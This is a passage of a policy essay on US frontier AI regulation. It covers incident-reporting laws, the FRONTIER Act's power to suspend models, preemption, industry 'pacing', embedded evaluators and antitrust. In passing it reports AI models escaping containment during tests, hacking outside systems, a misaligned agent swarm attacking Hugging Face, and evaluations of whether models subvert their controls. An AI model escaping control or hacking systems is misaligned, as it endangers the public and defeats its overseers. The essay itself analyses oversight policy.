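Revenue limits spare start-ups paperwork, but a small developer's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. The rules mostly require reports rather than licences, so developers can release a model without waiting for official approval. In California, a company has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

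Exemptions and phased dates reduce the burden further. The EU broadly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption looks generous given that models escaped during tests over the summer, but signatories to the Code agree to manage risks during development too. The EU's duties for new frontier models took effect in August 2025, and its fines took effect a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

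### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models. In 2021 the Commission estimated that making a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 compliant would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying its compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, projected that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers who worked on the Commission's cost figures objected that this projection applied the full cost to companies that already did much of the required work.

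A frontier developer's compliance costs depend little on how many customers it has. Suppose, as an invented example, that complying takes 50 people at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 5 percent for one earning $500 million, which is California's revenue threshold. This difference is why a revenue threshold matters and why complaints about paperwork from the largest companies are unconvincing.

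Disclosure has other drawbacks. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. SB 53 lets companies redact such material, which reduces the danger but leaves outsiders less to check.

A law that can delay a model could cost far more. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20 percent, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay would cost $1.5 billion, or 60 times the annual cost of the hypothetical compliance staff. Regulation's effect on innovation therefore depends much less on the reports than on how often officials would stop a model without good reason.

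### A federal power to stop a model

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, includes only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) describes three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion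 in spending, must hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The law would require this comparison without settling how to make it, and economists' answers vary enormously with their assumptions. The developer would also pay the verifier, giving the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to limit this problem by requiring the government to license verifiers and report each year on their independence.

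If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

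These limits make a needless delay less likely to last long. A mistaken order would still set a developer back substantially, because at METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task AI can do would grow by about a third in 45 days and by more than three-quarters in 90. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem. Developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and a Secretary with the same evidence might be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

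A company that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. If a new model raised revenue by 20 percent for a company earning $65 billion a year, it would bring in about $36 million a day, so the company could profit even while paying the daily fine for one violation. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which is likely to deter executives more than the fines.

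The bill lets officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would spare smaller companies as training budgets grow, but would not help with dangerous models that become cheaper to build.

Senate negotiators were drafting similar legislation in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators, who included Republican majority leader John Thune, had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

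### Whether federal law should override the states

Both proposals would override some state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters think developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules for one model. Adam Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states had more than 1,000 AI bills pending, including about 50 in California and over 130 in New York, and that a patchwork of laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Trump gave a similar reason in his December 2025 order against state regulation and said start-ups would suffer most, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

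The argument is much stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety law. Most of those bills did not address catastrophic risk, and only three states have enacted frontier laws, which are similar to one another. A start-up below the revenue limit is exempt from most of their requirements, and a large developer could often use nearly the same framework in all three states.

Some state bills may also be open to constitutional challenge. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that some would impose costs outside the state far greater than their local benefits. They wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Supreme Court has made such challenges difficult. In 2023 it rejected one to a California law on pork, even though farmers outside the state bore most of the cost.

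Two attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed in Congress by the time the White House published a framework in March 2026 (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus*, 2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

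The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. States could not impose additional transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed this version, according to Capitol Releases. The advocacy group ARI still objects to the preemption and adds in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

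Replacing the state laws with a single national rule is a fair exchange if the national rule is at least as strict and officials enforce it. The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders go beyond what California requires. However, the bill gives officials 180 days to write some of its most important rules, and by then AI could be doing tasks three times as long as it can now. Keeping each state duty until its federal replacement takes effect would avoid a gap and add little burden for developers, since they already comply with the state laws.

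### From disclosure to a ban

Other proposals differ mainly in what a government could do after learning of a danger. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would create "one federal rulebook" and a duty of care for AI developers, along with rules on children and online platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A duty of care mostly takes effect after harm occurs, when a court decides whether a company was careless. It lets developers choose their own safeguards but, like other forms of liability, is a weak deterrent against catastrophes.

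Anthropic wants the United States to regulate frontier models more like aircraft. An outside tester would examine each model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse its release if the risk was unacceptable. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws that were weaker than this proposal, and in November 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, went further by proposing evaluators embedded in AI companies. Unlike voluntary policies, the proposed rules would give the government the power to stop a release. They would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors, though a leading company may gain from rules that burden its competitors.

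Senator Chris Van Hollen would add a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. It is hard to decide where ordinary automation ends and recursive self-improvement begins. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, and even Anthropic, which is well placed to study the question, found its own threshold for automated research hard to apply. A vague ban could outlaw useful programming tools, or prohibit nothing if courts read it narrowly.

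Senator Bernie Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Developers would have to stop whether or not a model had failed a test, which would protect people from dangers that tests miss but give up the benefits of safe models. The case for stopping is strongest for superintelligence, since nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. A ban would be easier to defend if it specified what evidence would end it. This would also make it more like an if-then commitment whose required response is very demanding.

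### Whether to wait for evidence

The best argument for waiting is that legislators are likely to regulate the wrong thing. If Congress had copied Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous replication into law, developers might still be delaying models because of it, even though Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint a year later. Anthropic says it supported only transparency at first because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. The American Enterprise Institute also favours mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

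Another reason to wait is that early legislation may be hard to undo. An agency with a large staff and established procedures seldom gives up its powers, even when the danger turns out to be small. Companies that have paid to comply may come to support a rule that keeps out competitors.

However, waiting for the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would mean waiting for a catastrophe. Laws also take time to pass and take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. At the current rate of growth measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would increase more than 30-fold in those 18 months. A government that starts drafting a law after a clear warning may finish long after the models it had in mind are out of date. Companies also hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep some of it private, so a government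 that refuses to regulate without evidence may never see it.

The case for early disclosure rules is very strong because they cost large developers little, do not delay models, and help determine whether stricter rules are necessary. The case for a power to block models is stronger now than it was in 2023, because models have since broken into other companies' systems and developers have repeatedly found that their own safeguards were not ready. There is still little evidence about exactly where to set thresholds for novel weapons or automated research. That is a reason to leave those thresholds out of the statute, but not to leave the government without any power to act.

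Governments can also prepare a law before they need it. In 2025 CNAS recommended that the White House science office plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Congress could go further by passing such rules in advance and specifying what would trigger them, such as a serious escape or a company's refusal to share its test results. This would be an if-then commitment by the government, and people who disagree about the danger could support it for the same reasons they support a company's if-then commitment.

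### What the new Congress can do

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Both candidates to lead the Senate's new majority have promised to act on AI. Chris Van Hollen wants to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer said that Democrats were preparing comprehensive legislation for January (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men asking for a plan on the first day that would support outside evaluation, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator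 Hickenlooper, 2026).

Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even then at least four Republicans would have to agree. That looks possible because Republican leaders were negotiating in September over a power to block models. Trump could still veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. He wants companies to police themselves, so he may accept audits and incident reports more readily than a power to stop releases.

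Democrats may also hesitate to let the Commerce Department decide which AI models to suspend. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of a "corrupt abuse of power" in a dispute involving Nvidia. The court review in the FRONTIER Act would help address this concern, as would giving the decision to an independent agency.

Congress can investigate without Trump's signature or 60 votes in the Senate. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee could demand those warnings, along with the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published about what their pauses achieved. Those figures would help Congress judge whether a compulsory delay would be worthwhile.

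## Coordinated slowing by the leading companies

A new law would take months to pass and longer to take effect. The leading AI companies could slow down together sooner. In September 2026, the leaders of four of these companies publicly supported the idea, which they call "pacing".

Pacing slows all the leading companies, whether or not any model has reached the threshold at which an if-then commitment would hold that model back. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Unlike a halt, pacing lets capabilities keep growing. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows tenfold in a year, and at half that rate it would still grow about threefold.

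### Why thresholds may act too late

The case for coordinated slowing rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If each new model speeds up research, the next one arrives sooner, and developers have less time to act on a warning before the danger occurs.

Suppose a test triggers a warning when a model reaches one-sixth of the dangerous level, the margin Anthropic chose in 2023. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the developer has about nine months to prepare. If progress were three times as fast, it would have about three months, and some safeguards take longer to build.

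Anthropic may already have crossed one of its early-warning thresholds without a warning being given. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, and the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles in about that time.

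*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares blocking models one at a time to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Blocking a dangerous model also doesn't stop thieves from stealing a company's research methods and using them to build one themselves.

Some researchers doubt that runaway self-improvement is coming. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this would speed up AI capabilities. The sign of a runaway would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking, rather than one that is very short but constant.

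### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

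The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, without committing anyone to use it. That may help explain why so many senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

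In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for the slowing itself, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is speculative, but the July attack did happen, and it involved models that their developer thought it had contained.

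Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed it, because nobody had a good answer for how they would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

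His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

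### What the other companies endorsed and did

Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed working through. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

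Endorsing an essay is easy, so what the companies did next is better evidence of their willingness to slow down. Anthropic has done the most. It gave evaluators access, postponed its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted a short waiting period before new models can help with research. OpenAI paused training for 11 days, though only after another escape, and has signed agreements with four outside assessors. The main public step by Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) appears to be signing the White House Accord, which does not limit the speed of development.

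### Amodei's five principles for a law

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. The first three would strengthen oversight. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

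The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have long used AI for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data, but a model might one day build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could increase this period substantially.

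A regulator would have to define "significantly greater" carefully. A model that can do tasks 76 percent longer than its predecessor would presumably count, but a company could get the same gain from five successive models that each improved on the last by 12 percent. The rule would also need to cover customers. If a company could sell a new model during the waiting period, a competitor might use it for AI research before the company that built it could.

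The fifth principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would block companies from training or deploying models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles a series of compulsory if-then commitments, in which each increase in capability requires more protection than the last. It would partly make up for a weakness of the speed limit, whose waiting period ends after a set time whether or not the model is safe. But it depends on the same tests and thresholds that companies already struggle with.

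Anthropic's voluntary version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait, applies only to models that advance the frontier. Work on safety and security is exempt, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

### How much delay each limit would produce

Companies can slow AI development by limiting computing power, automated research, training runs or releases. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and favours a long slowdown, has estimated how much several of these limits would delay progress. The table gives median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and a rough estimate for a cap on computing power from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

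| Limit | Who would check it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model can improve its successors | Embedded evaluators | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| The same wait, at 60 to 90 days | Embedded evaluators | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Embedded evaluators | 2 to 3 days |
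| At most 15% of computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | Independent auditors | About a year |
| Blocking models that lack adequate safeguards | Government or licensed testers | Depends on how many models fail |

Delaying one training run achieves so little because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and slows the work on each successor. But research also continues during each wait, using a model only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A simpler calculation by the mathematician Olle Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days, but it assumes no progress during the waits.

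The cap's larger effect can be estimated from an illustrative disclosure by Larsen and Dean, in which a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to capability research. Capping that share at 15 percent would leave the company with less than a quarter of its original computing power for this research. If its total computing power tripled every year, it would take about 16 months to regain the original amount, and it would remain that far behind where it would have been without the cap. Research also depends on things other than computing power, so an overall delay of about a year is plausible.

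Auditors would have to decide what counts as capability research, and companies would have reasons to label it as something else. Larsen and Dean address one form of mislabelling by counting as research some of the computing that serves customers, if the company also trains its models on the results. They would shift most of the freed computing to serving customers, so companies would recover part of the cost as revenue. A percentage cap favours whoever has the most chips, because 15 percent of a larger total allows more research.

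*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period brings more lasting benefits. All these estimates come from one group's model or from closely related work, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They are most useful for ranking the limits, and a restriction on research computing ranks well above a delay to one training run.

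### Embedded evaluators

These limits would last only if competitors could tell whether a company was obeying them. Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

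Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with office space, access badges and company laptops. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak to employees. To verify a waiting period, they could check whether researchers had used a new model before the period ended, which nobody could learn by testing the model.

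Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, is a less obvious choice by that standard. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. There is no settled way to pay for this work, and evaluators paid by the company they assess would have the same reason to be lenient as the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

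METR's early work shows both the value and the limits of access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and perhaps even a safety concern, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

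OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

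In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. He seems to be right, because a team that examines one training run for a fixed period can assess that run well but could easily miss a broken promise elsewhere in the company.

Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. AI evaluators lack the independence and authority of these supervisors. A bank cannot choose its supervisors, end their access or redact what they report to their agency, and the agency can order the bank to change. Even those powers are not always enough, as Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)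 warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory and let the government block a model, bringing AI evaluators closer to the banking precedent than any voluntary arrangement has.

### Why competition law may stand in the way

American antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint decision to hold back better models could look like one. Within ten days of the September endorsements, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

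Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the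 Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

The companies can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Each can slow down by itself, publish its policy and lobby for a law that binds everyone. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. In November, *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) featured a debate over whether existing principles are enough or agencies should give clearer guidance.

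Pacing depends most on competitors agreeing how fast to train or release models, and such an agreement also carries the greatest legal risk. A government rule would largely remove that risk, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. If Congress grants an exemption before such a rule exists, it should cover only specified safety measures, expire after a fixed time and let an agency attend the talks. A broad exemption would let four companies with strong reasons to limit competition decide how much competition is safe.

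### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In the earlier calculation of when a delay is worthwhile, this means that r, the share of the loss that the delay prevents, could be large. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk, but to halve it in two years, the work would have to remove about 29 percent of the remaining risk each year. If it removed 10 percent a year, two years would cut the risk by only 19 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 16.

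*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress in making AI safe and from the ability to judge how risky it is. Restraint is useful mainly if at least one of the other two improves in the meantime.

Some of that improvement mostly needs time. Companies have to hire security staff and rebuild their computing clusters, software maintainers have to patch the flaws that AI finds, and legislators need time to act. A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices takes months however good the models are. The technology for checking how rival companies or countries are using their chips is also immature, and Fist and Khan report that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on it. An extra year would clearly help with all of this.

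Other work needs stronger models. Researchers cannot test whether a training method still produces honest behaviour in a much more capable model until they have one, a point Amodei makes about 2023. In a long halt, they would eventually learn less and less from studying the same models. A waiting period avoids much of this problem because safety researchers can use the new model at once, while the people who would use it to build a successor have to wait. A waiting period does not help with security, which has to be ready before the model exists because a thief could take the weights on the first day.

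Safety researchers may also lack computing power more than they lack time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Also taking computing power from capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety. The model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it does not cover a slowdown of many years. Still, the results suggest that companies could reduce risk considerably by giving safety researchers more computing power,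 even before they agree to limit the pace of development.

Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough. He expects researchers to need many years, even with AI's help, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks taking that long would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

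Amodei's claim is convincing for security, testing and legislation, where people already know roughly what to do but have not had time. It is much less certain for alignment. His proposals may also fail to provide the time. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, far less than a year. Only a longer waiting period, a cap on research computing, or a pacing rule that blocked some models for a long time would bring the delay close to a year.

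### Capture, vagueness and inadequacy

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage, for instance by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and supports it now that Anthropic is ahead.

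By Sacks's test, Anthropic has at least partly answered him, since it postponed a model and adopted a waiting period that no law required. But 14 days is a short delay, and a company might gladly accept it in exchange for favourable rules. The content of the rules better indicates whether they would entrench the leaders. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would mostly burden the company in front and help others catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits because it had complied (Mowshowitz quotes both passages). A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want the opposite. The objection is much stronger against the antitrust exemption, which would let the leaders make agreements among themselves.

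In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection that applies whatever anyone's motives are. He agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed how to slow it. Karpf's objection is a good reason to give the decisions to a public agency. Amodei's November proposals mostly do that, although the agency would still depend heavily on the companies for information.

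Another complaint is that pacing is too vague to support or oppose. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that "no one knows what that means", so opponents attack things that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring. Mowshowitz likewise asks what concrete steps pacing requires. The November essay partly answers this, because a company can obey or break a waiting period of a stated length. The fifth principle remains vague, since Amodei's summary does not specify how much safety each gain in capability requires. Fist and Khan add that without better ways to verify an agreement, pacing could become a euphemism for a pause, because simple prohibitions are easier to check than limits on particular kinds of research.

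Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the plan is inadequate. He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not accept that this will remain true on the way to superintelligence. If he is right, a slower race gives companies time to fix their security and monitoring but leaves the hardest problem unsolved.

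Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that Amodei proposes slowing from 90 to about 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does, which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei's reasons for not stopping are that authoritarian states might build AI first and that people would lose great benefits.

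Häggström's analogy is unfair in one respect, because a company that stops, unlike a driver, is still exposed to whatever its competitors build. But he is right that 14 days is very little for a danger that Amodei himself says could be catastrophic within a year. Even Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown, sees some value in the experiment as practice, since a company that has learned to keep its newest model out of its own research for two weeks could do so for three months if a law or agreement required it.

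## What delay means when rival states keep going

A law or agreement that slows American companies does not bind developers in China. Amodei left deals with authoritarian governments for the last of his three steps. Many opponents of a slowdown think this gap makes it pointless, arguing that China will take the lead if the United States holds back its models.

The argument against slowing down while rivals continue can rest on power or on safety. Better AI may bring economic and military strength, so a country that slows down makes itself weaker. And if a less careful country reaches a dangerous capability first, the world faces the danger anyway, and the careful country has less influence over it. Two companies that each gain by going ahead have the same problem, but a government can make both of them wait, whereas no government has authority over the United States and China.

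*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the rivalry with China very seriously, but it rejects as incoherent some people's conclusion that Washington should impose no requirements on AI companies. How much restraint the rivalry allows depends mainly on the size of the American lead.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is M months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the United States slows to a fraction v of that speed, its lead shrinks by 1 − v months every month, so the lead lasts

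M/(1 − v) months.

In that time the United States makes v × M/(1 − v) months of progress instead of M/(1 − v). The difference is exactly M. A slowdown therefore buys M months in all, whatever v is. With a lead of six months:

| American speed | How long the lead lasts | American progress in that time | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
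| 90% of full speed | 60 months | 54 months | 6 months |

Once the lead has gone, the most advanced models are Chinese, and further American restraint no longer delays them.

A six-month lead is far more time than any developer has used for delay so far. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use only about a third of it, by the AI Futures Project's estimate. A cap on research computing that delayed progress by a year would use twice the entire lead. The argument that delay would let China catch up is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but weak against the measures companies have tried.

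A slowdown also has to start early enough and be large enough to use the full lead. If a country with a six-month lead is 12 months from a dangerous capability at full speed, it would have to slow to two-thirds speed to reach it in 18 months, at the same time as its rival. Slowing to 90 percent of full speed would delay it by only about 40 days.

People who mainly fear Chinese dominance will think six months of safety work doesn't justify losing an advantage, while those who mainly fear losing control of AI will think a lead is wasted if nobody uses it for safety. The calculation also treats the United States as one developer. A single company can use only its lead over its nearest competitor, which may well be another American company.

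### Copying, theft and export controls

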